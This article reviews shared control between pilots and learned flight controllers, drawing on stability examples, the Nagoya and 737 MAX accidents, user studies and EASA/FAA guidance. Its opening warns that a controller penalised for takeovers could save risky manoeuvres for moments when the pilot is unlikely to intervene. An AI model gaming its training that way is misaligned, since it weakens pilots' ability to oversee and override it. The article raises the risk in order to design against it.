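Predicting when the pilot will take over becomes dangerous if the prediction affects how hard the controller is to override, or if the controller uses it in planning. If training penalises the controller for every takeover, as h does in Banik and Hovakimyan's model, the controller can reduce the penalty by flying better, but also by saving risky manoeuvres for moments when the pilot is unlikely to take over. A reasonable limit is that a prediction may make an override easier or smoother, but never delay or weaken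 it.

The same question comes up just after a takeover, when the person may fly or drive badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well drivers will control a car in those first seconds. It uses a simulated driver trained by reinforcement learning with three human limits: it misjudges distances, is especially averse to objects that approach quickly, and its actions take effect after a delay. The system continually adjusts the strength of each limit to match a real driver's steering and pedal use.

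In a study with 41 people, the system detected more dangerous takeovers than versions that didn't adjust, and detected them earlier. Its estimates also changed in step with measurements of the drivers' eyes. The task is difficult; Sun and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to separate good from bad control within three seconds that scored only 64% on a measure combining misses and false alarms.

Sun and colleagues want the car to use such predictions to detect and correct unsafe inputs. That makes sense when the car has asked a distracted driver to take over. But after an override, the person may have taken control because the automation was wrong, and a correction could repeat the automation's mistake. In the descent example, the controller could classify steering away from the cable as a bad takeover. Any correction just after an override should therefore rely on something other than the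 controller's perception of the scene, such as a separate limit on height or speed.

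## How do the pilot and the controller end up fighting each other?

When a pilot and a controller share control, a disagreement between them can last, and each one's corrections can make the other's larger. An override ends the disagreement by giving control to one of them. Even when they have the same goal, their combined inputs can make the aircraft oscillate. The first examples below cover only a drone's sideways position, to keep the arithmetic short.

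### Stuck in the middle

Suppose the pilot wants the drone 2 metres to the left of where it is, and the controller wants it 2 metres to the right. Each commands a speed proportional to the distance from its own target, and the drone flies at the average:

dx/dt = ½[k(x_h − x) + k(x_r − x)] = k[(x_h + x_r)/2 − x]

Here x is the drone's position, x_h and x_r are the two targets, and k measures how strongly the pilot and the controller each correct. The speed is zero only at the midpoint between the targets, so the drone stays there. With k at 0.5 per second, the pilot commands 1 metre per second to the left and the controller commands 1 metre per second to the right. Both commands continue because the drone is at neither target. A bystander would see a drone hovering calmly. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the drone starts moving right at 0.5 metres per second.

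Most pilots and autopilots correct harder when an error persists. Suppose each party also adds 0.1 metres per second to its command for every second the drone is a metre from that party's target. The drone is 2 metres from both targets, so the two commands grow by 0.2 metres per second every second in opposite directions, and the drone still doesn't move. If the pilot can command up to 3 metres per second and the controller only 2, the controller reaches its limit after five seconds. The pilot's command keeps growing, and the drone eventually settles at her target.

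The drone is where she wants it, but she has to keep commanding 2 metres per second to the left to hold it there. If she lets go now, it will move away at 1 metre per second, twice as fast as before. This is the same windup that affects an autopilot during an override, except that here the pilot's commands build up as well as the controller's.

### Too much help

Now suppose the pilot and the controller are both steering the drone toward the same line. Each corrects with a gain of 2.5 per second and responds to the error from 0.4 seconds earlier. Gain times delay is then 1.0, which is below the limit of π/2 (about 1.57) for the feedback equation in the first section, so either one alone would bring the drone back to the line.

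If the system adds the pilot's and the controller's commands, the total gain is 5 per second and the product of gain and delay is 2.0. The drone swings from side to side, and the swings almost double in size with each 1.5-second cycle. A 10-centimetre error grows to about 1.3 metres in six seconds.

This result assumes that the drone's speed follows the summed command exactly, both parties have the same delay, nothing reaches a limit, and neither party changes its gain. Averaging the commands instead of adding them would keep the total gain at 2.5 and the loop stable. A pilot who noticed the problem could also stabilize the loop by cutting her gain from 2.5 to below about 1.4, but she might not do so before the swings became dangerous.

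The controller's delay matters as much as its strength. An equally strong controller with no delay would keep the loop stable however slowly the pilot reacted. With a delay of 0.2 seconds the loop would still be stable, but with 0.3 seconds it would not. A small network running on the drone itself should easily be fast enough to keep the loop stable, but a controller that depends on a video link or a large model may not be.

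In the unstable case, the pilot and the controller give identical commands at every moment because both respond to the same error after the same delay. Strictly speaking, they are not in conflict, although the pilot may well feel that something is fighting her.

A *pilot-induced oscillation* is an oscillation sustained by the pilot's own corrections. The name wrongly implies that this pilot is at fault, when her way of flying would be safe without the controller. Letting go of the stick would stop the oscillation here because it brings the product back to 1.0, but it would also leave the controller flying alone.

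### When the actuators can't keep up

Actuators also have a top speed, and reaching it adds delay. Suppose a control surface can move at 15° per second, and the combined command swings 10° each way every two seconds. The surface can't keep up, so it moves back and forth at its top speed, reaching only 7.5° each way and peaking about 0.23 seconds after the command does.

A pilot who sees a weak response is likely to move the stick further. If the command swings 20° each way, the surface still reaches only 7.5°, but it peaks 0.38 seconds late, which adds another 0.15 seconds of delay to the loop. When a system adds the pilot's and controller's commands, each needs only half as much movement to reach the surface's rate limit, so a pilot could reach it with stick movements that would cause no trouble alone.

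### Reading a correction as a wish

The gains in the last two examples were fixed, but many learned controllers adjust to the pilot's commands while the pilot adjusts to the controller.

Suppose the pilot wants to fly forward at 1 metre per second. The drone flies at the average of her command and the controller's, and the controller starts by commanding 0.6. The drone is too slow, so she pushes the stick to 1.4, which makes the average 1.0. If the controller treats 1.4 as her target speed, it commands 1.4 as well, and the drone speeds up to 1.4. She eases the stick back to 0.6 to bring the average back to 1.0. The controller copies that too, the drone slows to 0.6, and she has to push to 1.4 again.

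A more cautious controller might move only a fraction f of the way towards the pilot's command each time. In this simple model, where the two take turns and the pilot always compensates in full, each round multiplies the controller's error by

1 − f/(1 − α)

where α is the controller's share of the blend. With α = 0.5 and f = 1, the factor is −1 and the cycle never ends. With f = 0.5 it is zero, and the error disappears after one round. But if the controller has an 80% share and copies the pilot fully, the factor is −4. She has to exaggerate her corrections to have any effect, the controller takes the exaggeration literally, and the error quadruples every round. The error shrinks only if f is below 2(1 − α), so a controller with more authority has to revise its view of the pilot more slowly.

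The better remedy is for the controller to account for its own contribution. When the pilot commands 1.4 and the controller commands 0.6, the average is 1.0, the speed she wants. A controller that inferred her intended speed from the motion she settles on, rather than from the stick alone, would be correct, at least once she had finished adjusting. Javdani and colleagues take the precaution of updating goal probabilities only from the user's inputs, but this doesn't solve the problem, because some of those inputs are reactions to the robot.

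### Practising against resistance

Some of Backman and colleagues' simulated pilots steered harder the longer a disagreement lasted, like the pilot in the standoff whose command kept growing. A controller that keeps resisting such a pilot is penalized for disagreeing and tends to land in the wrong place, so training should discourage resistance. It should also teach the controller that a pilot who steers hard may be objecting to what the controller has just done rather than signaling a new goal.

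Training with simulated pilots covers only the reactions that the designer thought to simulate. If a simulated pilot responds instantly, the product of the pilot's gain and delay is zero, so a very strong controller may look safe in training but oscillate with a real person, who reacts after a delay. Simulated pilots with a fixed willingness to conform also leave out people whose behavior changes, such as a pilot who gets frightened and starts resisting everything the controller does, or one who learns that the drone obeys only half of each command and doubles every command to compensate.

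Designers could address some of these gaps with little effort by giving simulated pilots a range of reaction delays and letting their willingness to conform change during a flight. But designers can't simulate every strategy that real pilots will invent after a month of flying with the controller.

### Nagoya, 1994

The best-documented conflicts between pilots and automation happened on airliners, and none involved a learned controller. An airliner's control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the tail. They are attached to the stabiliser, a larger surface that also pivots, but slowly. Pilots and automation both use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft.

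On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet, which increased thrust and selected a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing. The captain told him to disengage the mode. The aircraft levelled off, and the first officer pushed the nose down to regain the descent path.

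Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, both autopilots came on. The cockpit recording contains no definite sign that either pilot announced this or meant to do it. Over the next 18 seconds or so, the stabiliser moved from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, while the elevators kept moving nose-down. Their effects roughly balanced, and the aircraft continued towards the runway.

The autopilots stayed on for about 30 seconds, and the stabiliser remained at −12.3° for more than 20 seconds after they disengaged. The captain took the controls at about 510 feet, with the elevators near their nose-down limit. Nine seconds later the thrust levers moved well forward. Engines mounted under the wings push the nose up when thrust rises, and the elevators could move almost no further to counter this. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, lost speed and dived into the ground,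 killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that the commission faulted the design of the flight control computers, the crew, and the crew's training. The crew had tried to overpower the autopilot by hand instead of disengaging the go-around mode. Airbus had already offered a modification to the computers, but only as a recommendation, and China Airlines planned to install it the next time the computers needed repair.

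As with the drone, the pilot and the autopilots counteracted each other, but here they used different control surfaces. Switching off the autopilots stopped their commands but did not reverse the effects of those already given.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high in manual flight with the flaps up. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But the original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and if the reading was still high five seconds after a pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

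On 29 October 2018, a faulty left-hand sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21° higher than the right-hand one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. The captain trimmed nose-up after each activation, bringing the stabiliser back to between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

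The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In the last 54 seconds, the automatic trim ran nose-down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer pulled on the column with 65 pounds of force, then 82, then 93 (about 410 newtons), but this wasn't enough, and all 189 people on board died.

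On other 737s, pulling back on the column triggers a switch that cuts off any stabiliser trim opposing the pull. KNKT explains that the MAX disabled this cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS needed to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the crew didn't know MCAS existed, and Boeing had assumed pilots would deal with a malfunction within three seconds. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the investigators' finding that the crew reacted to the growing force on the control column rather than to MCAS itself. They first countered the force with the column, which explains why they took longer to use the trim switches.

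On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5° just after take-off, while the right one read about 15°. The Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) records four MCAS commands. The first lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser nose-down to 2.1 units while the captain pulled back on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which moved the stabiliser back by 0.2 units. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again.

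The crew then cut off power to the trim motor, so the third command had no effect. The cutout also disables the pilots' electric trim. More than two and a half minutes later, the recorder shows them using electric trim again, so the power was back on. Five seconds after their last trim input, a fourth command moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. When their pull on the control column eased from 100 pounds to 78 over three and a half seconds, the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to nearly 8° below it. They pulled with up to 110 pounds but didn't recover, and 157 people died.

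The US accident investigator, the NTSB, disputes parts of the Ethiopian report. It concluded that a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane, and pointed out that Boeing had sent every operator information about MCAS four months before the crash. If so, telling airlines that a system exists does little to protect against it.

### What carries over to learned controllers

These accidents can't show how often or in what way a learned controller would go wrong, because the automation did what its designers had specified, in a mode the crew didn't want or with a false sensor reading. But some features of how the crew and the automation shared control would be just as dangerous with a neural network issuing the commands.

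A pilot and a controller can end up fighting each other when they move separate actuators. If both command the same surface, a blend or a filter can compare their commands before the surface moves. With separate surfaces, each command can be acceptable alone while the two together use up the aircraft's control authority. A quadrotor has no stabiliser to move separately, but a learned controller that slowly adjusts an offset beneath the pilot's stick would create a similar problem. An arbitration rule therefore has to cover everything the controller can change.

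The automation also had *hidden authority*. At Nagoya, the aircraft was still descending more or less normally when its elevators were almost at their limit, so its flight path gave little sign of how close the crew were to losing control. The motion of the drone hovering between two targets also gives little sign of the conflict between pilot and controller.

Finally, MCAS could *activate repeatedly*, and a limit on each activation didn't limit the total. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2 units, the pilot trims back 1 unit before letting go, and the elevators can balance up to 4 units. The peaks are 2, 3, 4 and then 5 units, so the fourth activation exceeds what the elevators can balance. If the pilot trims back the full 2 units each time, the peak stays at 2. KNKT says MCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would do this. A learned gate or filter that intervenes repeatedly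 could cause the same build-up if the effects of each intervention last after it hands back control.

The changes to MCAS address these points fairly directly. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes revised software that compares both sensors and activates only once in each period of high angle of attack. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilot still has enough elevator to control the aircraft. A separate monitor detects and shuts down erroneous trim commands, so safety no longer depends on how fast the crew reacts.

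### How to measure a fight

With a motorised stick or wheel, torque is the most direct measure of disagreement between the person and the controller. In *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, Izadi and Ghasemi (2020) use the torque between a car's steering wheel and its steering shaft. A driver turning the wheel unopposed also produces torque, so torque shows a conflict only when the person and the motor are pushing in opposite directions.

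The pilot's torque also depends on how tense she is. *Identification of the Feedback Component of the Neuromuscular System in a Pitch Control Task* (Damveld, Abbink and colleagues, 2010) cites experiments in which people told to hold a stick still made their limbs about ten times stiffer than when relaxed, and people told to give way made them about ten times softer. In the stick example from the haptic section, with a guidance stiffness of 10, raising the stiffness of the pilot's arm from 2 to 20 increases her torque from 0.5 to 2.1 N·m, although the two targets are as far apart as before. Damveld and colleagues also found that pilots tensed opposing muscles strongly during an ordinary pitch-tracking task, so a tense arm isn't proof of a fight.

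Where there is no motor, software can average the difference between the two commands over time, or count how often the pilot reverses the stick. The drone examples show why one measure isn't enough:

| | Do the commands oppose each other? | Average difference | Stick reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff between two targets | Constantly | 2 m/s, then growing | None |
| Same target, too much gain | Never | Zero | About 80 a minute |
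| Corrections misread as wishes | Never, since both are forward | About 0.4 m/s | At every correction |

A monitor that detected only opposing commands would miss two of the three problems, and one that counted only reversals would miss the standoff. Neither would have worked at Nagoya if it had monitored only the column, because the autopilot was moving the stabiliser. It would have had to detect that the elevator and stabiliser were pushing the aircraft's nose in opposite directions.

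### Limiting authority

The simplest remedy is to limit what the controller can do, so that the pilot always has enough control left to overcome it. The limit has to apply to the accumulated effect of the controller's commands, as it now does for MCAS. To prevent oscillation, the limit has to apply to the combined gain of the pilot and the controller.

Both kinds of limit make the controller less useful. A controller that can never use more than a third of the available control can't perform a recovery that needs all of it, such as the F-16's automatic pull-up. A controller with a low gain corrects slowly after a gust. Loosening a limit so that the controller can handle emergencies may also give it enough control to cause an emergency.

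### Yielding to a pilot who keeps pushing

A controller can instead start with substantial authority and give it up when the pilot resists for long enough. If a motorised stick halves its guidance stiffness after each second of steady opposition, the torque the pilot needs in the earlier example falls from 3.4 N·m to 1.9, then 1.2, then 0.8. The resistance fades gradually, and she doesn't need to find a button.

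At Nagoya, the stabiliser moved at an average of about 0.4° per second while the elevators moved the other way. A rule that froze the stabiliser after three seconds of opposition would have stopped it after roughly 1.2° instead of 7°. But no single activation on the Lion Air flight lasted more than about eight seconds, so a rule that required ten seconds of unbroken opposition would never have triggered. The rule therefore has to add up the time spent in opposition across activations.

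A pilot who keeps resisting the automation may still be wrong, so Izadi and Ghasemi let the automation become either stiffer or softer. Their controller predicts a short way ahead and minimises the sum of three penalties: the wheel's distance from the driver's intended position, its distance from the automation's target position, and the torque between driver and automation. In simulations of a car approaching an obstacle, the automation softened when the aim was to give the driver authority, which reduced the disagreement. When the driver's steering was too weak to avoid the obstacle, the automation stiffened and took over.

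The driver was also simulated, so the work shows that the calculation can produce both behaviours, but not that people would accept them. The designer must still solve the hardest part, which is deciding whether the controller should yield to an opposing torque or keep resisting it. Choosing correctly requires knowing whose steering is inadequate. MCAS, in effect, kept overriding the pilots on the basis of a broken sensor. For a learned controller, yielding seems the better default, with exceptions only for dangers that a separate, well-tested system has confirmed.

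Yielding can also cause oscillation. The controller backs off, the pilot relaxes, the controller returns and the pilot pushes again. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, saw a similar effect with a robot arm putting a peg in a hole. Their arbitration weight switched back and forth rapidly when the person's and the machine's inputs were far apart and the peg was close to where the machine was likely to fail. Smoothing the weight with a time constant of 0.08 seconds, chosen to be slightly faster than a human reflex, stopped the switching. More smoothing would suppress slower oscillations, but the controller would take longer to yield to the pilot.

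### Showing the pilot what is happening

Eraslan and colleagues describe earlier work that blames many of these problems on pilots not knowing what the automation is doing, and proposes a more informative display. Owan and colleagues convey the machine's state through touch. The stiffness of their guidance force increases from 10 to 75 newtons per metre as the machine's share of control rises, so the operator can feel how confident the machine is.

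Displays are easy to add because they take no authority from either the pilot or the controller, but the accidents suggest that relying on them is risky. The Lion Air 737 had trim wheels next to the pilots that turned whenever the stabiliser moved, and an indicator that showed its position. But the control column was also shaking, the airspeed and altitude readings conflicted, and the first officer was leafing through a checklist for unreliable airspeed. A message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed never appeared, because an error in Boeing's software made it work only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which the airline hadn't bought.

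At Nagoya, the crew kept pushing against go-around mode even though the captain had twice told the first officer that the aircraft was in it. A display of how much elevator they had left and what was using it up might have helped them more than knowing the mode, but it would have competed for their attention during the last minute of the approach.

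## Do the results hold for trained pilots and certified aircraft?

Most participants in flight experiments with learned controllers were novices. In *From Novice to Skilled*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023) extended their drone-landing work to missions with several tasks, again mostly with beginners. *Flight Simulation-Driven Research into Simplified Vehicle Operations for Urban Air Mobility* (Chakraborty, Comer and colleagues, 2023), a study for the FAA, compared flight instructors, other pilots and non-pilots, but used conventional flight control. The table lists these two studies alongside the main flight studies from earlier sections.

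| Study | Participants | Vehicle | Controller | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 4 volunteers | Real quadrotor | Learned | Landings, crashes |
| Schaff and Walter | 16 volunteers | Simulated quadrotor | Learned | Targets reached, crashes |
| Backman and colleagues, 2022 | 28, mostly with 5 hours or less | Real drone | Learned | Landings, accuracy |
| Yin and colleagues | 6, untrained for the task | Simulated aeroplane | Learned | Collisions |
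| Backman and colleagues, 2023 | 29, mostly with 5 hours or less | Real drone | Learned | Landings, inspections |
| Eraslan and colleagues | 15, one a professional pilot | Laptop and joystick | Conventional | Tracking error |
| Ellerbroek and colleagues | 7 airline pilots | Simulated airliner | Conventional | Angle of attack |
| Van Baelen and colleagues, 2019 | 11 professional pilots | Simulated airliner | Conventional | Height lost, workload |
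| De Rooij and colleagues | 15 professional pilots, 1 instructor | Simulated airliner | Conventional | Time beyond limits |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 5 instructors, 9 other pilots, 7 non-pilots | Simulated air taxi | Conventional | Handling ratings, accuracy |

Every group of professional pilots in the table flew with conventional automation. The closest evidence on professionals working with a learned controller comes from medicine. Doctors who steered a guidewire through a model artery did no better with a learned controller than when using the robot alone.

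### Why gains for novices may not transfer

Suppose a controller rescues a fraction r of the flights that a pilot would have failed alone, and spoils a fraction w of the flights that would have succeeded. If the pilot succeeds alone with probability p, then

success with help = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)r

Suppose the controller rescues 90% of flights that would have failed (r = 0.9) and spoils 2% of those that would have succeeded (w = 0.02). A novice's success rate then rises from 50% to 94%, but a professional's failure rate rises from 1 flight in 1,000 to about 20 in 1,000. To leave this professional no worse off, the controller could spoil at most one good flight in about 1,100.

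A typical user study is far too small to test for that. Showing with 95% confidence that w is below one in 1,100 would take about 3,300 flights with none spoiled. Participants in the 2022 drone study made 280 assisted landings, so even with no failures, the study could have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.1%.

The numbers r and w may also be less favourable for professionals. The flights that a good pilot fails are likely to be hard ones, which the controller may fail too. When a good pilot gives a command that looks wrong, there is more often a reason for it, so a controller that refuses it is more likely to be mistaken.

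Games and short drone flights also leave out conditions that make arbitration harder:

- **Turbulence.** A controller trained in still air could read a pilot's constant corrections in rough air as changes of destination.
- **Failures.** If damage makes an aeroplane roll to the right, the pilot has to hold the stick left to keep the wings level. A controller trained only on undamaged aircraft could conclude that she wants to turn left.
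- **Monitoring.** Participants in these studies were either flying or waiting for a signal they knew would come. An airline pilot might watch a controller perform well for hours, then have a few seconds to notice that it has gone wrong.

### Skill and signals in a drone study

In the 2023 study, participants had to photograph some platforms and land on others. The controller had to infer both the intended platform and the task from the pilot's inputs. Pilots also controlled the drone's heading, which was fixed in the 2022 study. This made flying much harder, because when a drone faces its pilot, its left is the pilot's right.

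All 29 people flew with the controller's help in three versions: help alone, with red and green lights on the drone, and with an augmented-reality headset that showed the drone's position and heading. Ten of them came back the following week to fly without help.

| | Landing success | Inspection success |
|---|---|---|
| Help alone | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Help with lights | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Help with headset | 94.3% | 96.1% |
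| No help (10 people) | 16.7% | 54.3% |

Backman and colleagues estimated each person's skill from a questionnaire. When the controller assisted, skill made no detectable difference to success or accuracy, but more skilled pilots flew faster and took shorter routes. The researchers think this is because novices lost track of which way the drone was facing early in the approach, before they had given the controller any clue about their goal.

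This is weak evidence about experts. Only about two participants had more than 50 hours of drone experience, and success rates near 100% left little room for skill to matter. The ten people who flew unassisted were too few to show whether the controller helped or hindered the best pilots.

The controller's commands also differed less from the pilot's when the pilot was skilled. Backman and colleagues take this as a sign that the controller adjusted its help to the pilot's ability. But a skilled pilot's commands are probably closer to the controller's, so the difference would be smaller even if the controller did not adjust.

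The high success rates leave out some dangerous moments. In the 2023 study, a separate safety system pushed the drone back from out of bounds 119 times during 522 assisted missions. This happened once in the whole 2022 study, which counted such an event as a failure. The 2023 definition of success doesn't mention it.

The lights gave pilots some information about the controller's intentions. The controller had learned when to show each colour by training with simulated pilots, some of whom would finish a task only when the light was green. Nobody told the participants what the colours meant, but they soon worked out that green meant the drone was well placed to land or take a picture. With the lights, inspections took about 20% less time and participants reported less mental effort.

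However, a green light doesn't show which platform the controller has identified as the pilot's target. Pilots could also come to depend on the light. In one mission, the drone started close to the platform and already lined up with it, so the controller had little evidence of what the pilot wanted and was slow to show green. Some participants hovered and waited for the light when they would otherwise have tried to land.

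Backman, the lead researcher, also flew 20 missions outdoors with help and 20 without, using an onboard camera instead of the laboratory's motion-capture system to track the drone's position. Landing success was 80% with help and 45% without. The drone drifted and was less responsive to the controls, which made the controller less effective. These results come from one pilot who knew the system well, so they don't show how others would cope, but the drop from 96% indoors suggests how much the indoor results relied on precise position data.

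### One aircraft, two sets of controls

Chakraborty and colleagues, at Auburn University, studied "simplified vehicle operations", the idea of designing aircraft that need less pilot training because their computers handle more of the flying. They simulated an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. Participants flew it in two simulators with the same displays and core control software but different sticks.

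In the aeroplane-like simulator, pushing or pulling the right-hand stick made the aircraft descend or climb, and moving the stick sideways at low speed commanded a sideways speed. In the helicopter-like simulator, a left-hand lever controlled climb and descent, and moving the right-hand stick sideways commanded a bank angle.

The researchers used a questionnaire to calculate ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard measure of how easy an aircraft is to handle. The scale runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Two tasks gave these averages:

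| Task | Controls | Instructors | Other pilots | Non-pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, hold, descend | Aeroplane-like | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| | Helicopter-like | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Move sideways and stop | Aeroplane-like | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| | Helicopter-like | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

All three groups found it easier to move sideways and stop with the aeroplane-like controls, because they could stop by centring the stick. With the other controls, they had to bank the opposite way and judge when to level off. For climbing and descending, non-pilots preferred the separate lever, while instructors slightly preferred the stick, but the groups are too small for that difference to mean much.

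Training sometimes hindered pilots. In the helicopter-like simulator, pushing the right-hand stick forward made the aircraft speed up, which confused several aeroplane pilots. One instructor kept pulling back to control altitude, as in an aeroplane. A controller trained with simulated novices wouldn't have been exposed to such habits, and could treat the pull as a deliberate request to slow down.

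Two people in the study also said that the conventional automation that holds the aircraft in position seemed to counter their inputs. The researchers traced this to the rule for when the function switched on. One non-pilot made small alternating stick movements to keep the function from engaging. A learned controller that treated such movements as evidence of intent would wrongly infer where the pilot wanted to go.

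In Schaff and Walter's drone experiment, people flying without help had to control thrust and turning forces directly. Letting the stick command speed instead might have provided some of the learned controller's benefit. A fairer test would require a learned controller to beat the best conventional controls.

Chakraborty and colleagues left wind, turbulence and system failures for future work. The instructors had between 269 and 755 hours in command of aeroplanes, but none held an airline transport licence, so the study provides little evidence about airline crews.

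### Success and the sense of control

A pilot's sense of control can change while success stays nearly the same. In the 2023 drone study, the lights made almost no difference to success, but average agreement with "I understood what the assistant wanted me to do" rose from 2.45 to 3.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. Confidence in landing rose from 3.14 to 3.55.

Performance can also change while ratings of the aircraft stay the same. In the air-taxi study's precision hover, non-pilots were within the desired distance of their target an average of 49% of the time with the aeroplane-like controls and 65% with the helicopter-like ones. They gave both an average rating of 3.3.

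Neither study directly measured pilots' sense of control. The drone survey covered confidence, understanding and teamwork, and a pilot could score highly on all three while knowing that the controller was doing most of the flying. Handling ratings measure effort and satisfaction, which also differ from the sense of control.

A weak sense of control could lead a pilot to override a controller that is working well. An exaggerated sense of control is dangerous because a pilot who wrongly thinks she made a difficult landing herself may attempt one when the controller is off. Researchers could test for this by asking pilots after each flight how much of the correction was theirs and comparing their answers with the recorded commands. A good arbitration rule should let pilots judge their own contribution accurately as well as fly successfully.

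### What happens when the help stops

Assistance can teach a skill if it leaves the learner something to practise. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh et al., 2025) tested this with 50 people in a racing-car simulator. The automation was conventional and used a path planner and a simple control formula to follow an expert's laps.

Participants first drove alone, then with a blend that gave the automation 80% of the control over steering, throttle and brake. The system compared the two drives to find the skill that improved most with help, assuming the driver was most ready to learn that one. During five minutes of coaching, the driver had full control of the input for that skill, while the automation kept its 80% share of the other two.

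Thirty of the participants either received coaching or practised alone, and then all drove without help. Lap times fell by an average of 29 seconds with coaching and 11 seconds with solo practice. Coached drivers also drove more smoothly and left their lane less often. All three differences were statistically significant.

The coaching also told drivers which skill to work on, so some of the gain may have come from the advice rather than the shared control. No group received the same help with a randomly chosen skill, which would have tested the selection method. The final test came right after practice, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

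One driver felt no better while practising steering but thought their steering had improved afterwards. Drivers found the coaching more challenging than the general help, though about equally helpful. Judging help by how comfortable it feels could therefore favour help that teaches less.

*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) also reports that skills practised with assistance carried over when it was removed. In one test environment, nobody who started without assistance succeeded. But the study compared people who flew or drove alone first with people who did so after practising with assistance. The second group had more practice, so the result shows that assisted practice can be useful, but not that it is better than the same amount of unassisted practice.

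The earlier helicopter experiment with varying stick forces suggests that withdrawing help gradually may work better than stopping it all at once. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) applies the same idea to racing by reducing the force on the steering wheel as the driver improves.

The flight evidence is less encouraging. Ten people flew Backman and colleagues' drone alone after each completing 18 missions with help, and half of them never landed successfully. The researchers hadn't tested them alone beforehand, so it's unclear whether their skill had improved or declined, but assisted practice hadn't taught them to land reliably.

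These studies are about people learning a skill, not professional pilots, who could lose skills they already have. An experiment on skill loss would need to follow trained pilots over months of assisted flying and periodically test them without assistance, including in situations they rarely face.

### What regulators ask of learned systems

In September 2026, Europe's aviation rules for AI were still proposals. EASA published the first set in November 2025 and describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

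In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper, with comments due by 12 August, that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning for the first time. Most of the learned drone controllers described here use this method.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A learned controller that blends, filters or replaces a pilot's commands would probably be Level 2.

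EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants questions such as these:

- Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions?
- Is the human's expected role realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how do alerts, override and training support it?
- Were the training data representative, and does the model cope with new situations?
- How will the operator detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behavior after deployment?

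It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. These questions fit shared control well, but they are a basis for discussion and don't set pass criteria, such as a limit on how often a controller may refuse a correct command.

The same paper suggests that software tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks their output. A learned flight controller is unlikely to qualify for this exemption, because a pilot can't check commands issued several times a second. A cockpit adviser is easier to check. For example, one finalist in EASA's 2026 AI competition helps crews compare options, and its maker says the pilot "remains the decision-maker".

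The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed once training ends, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review work on certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). This plan to coordinate does not set a standard for learned controllers. Existing rules on disconnecting and overriding autopilots would still apply to a learned autopilot in an airliner.

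### Evidence for an arbitration rule

Under both regulators' guidance, a failure that could destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No user study could show that a learned controller meets this standard, so the case for one would have to combine experiments with strict limits on what the controller can do. The experiments should be designed to find the conditions in which sharing control makes things worse.

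A controller can't save a pilot who is determined to crash and has the authority to do it. A reasonable requirement is that every kind of pilot in a stated range is at least as safe with the controller as without it. Average results can't show that a controller meets this requirement. Schaff and Walter's controller, for example, reduced crashes for most people but almost always kept one simulated pilot from reaching the target.

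The range of pilots should include those who freeze, react late, resist every correction or bring habits from another aircraft. Designers could search for other dangerous behavior by training a simulated pilot to find inputs that are safe without the controller but cause a crash with it. The simulated pilot would need human reaction times, since otherwise the search could turn up failures that no person could cause.

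Tests should include cases where the controller may pursue the wrong goal, such as destinations absent from its training data and hazards that only the pilot can see, like the cable in the descent example. They should count safe landings in the wrong place separately from successes and measure how far the aircraft travels before it follows the pilot's commands.

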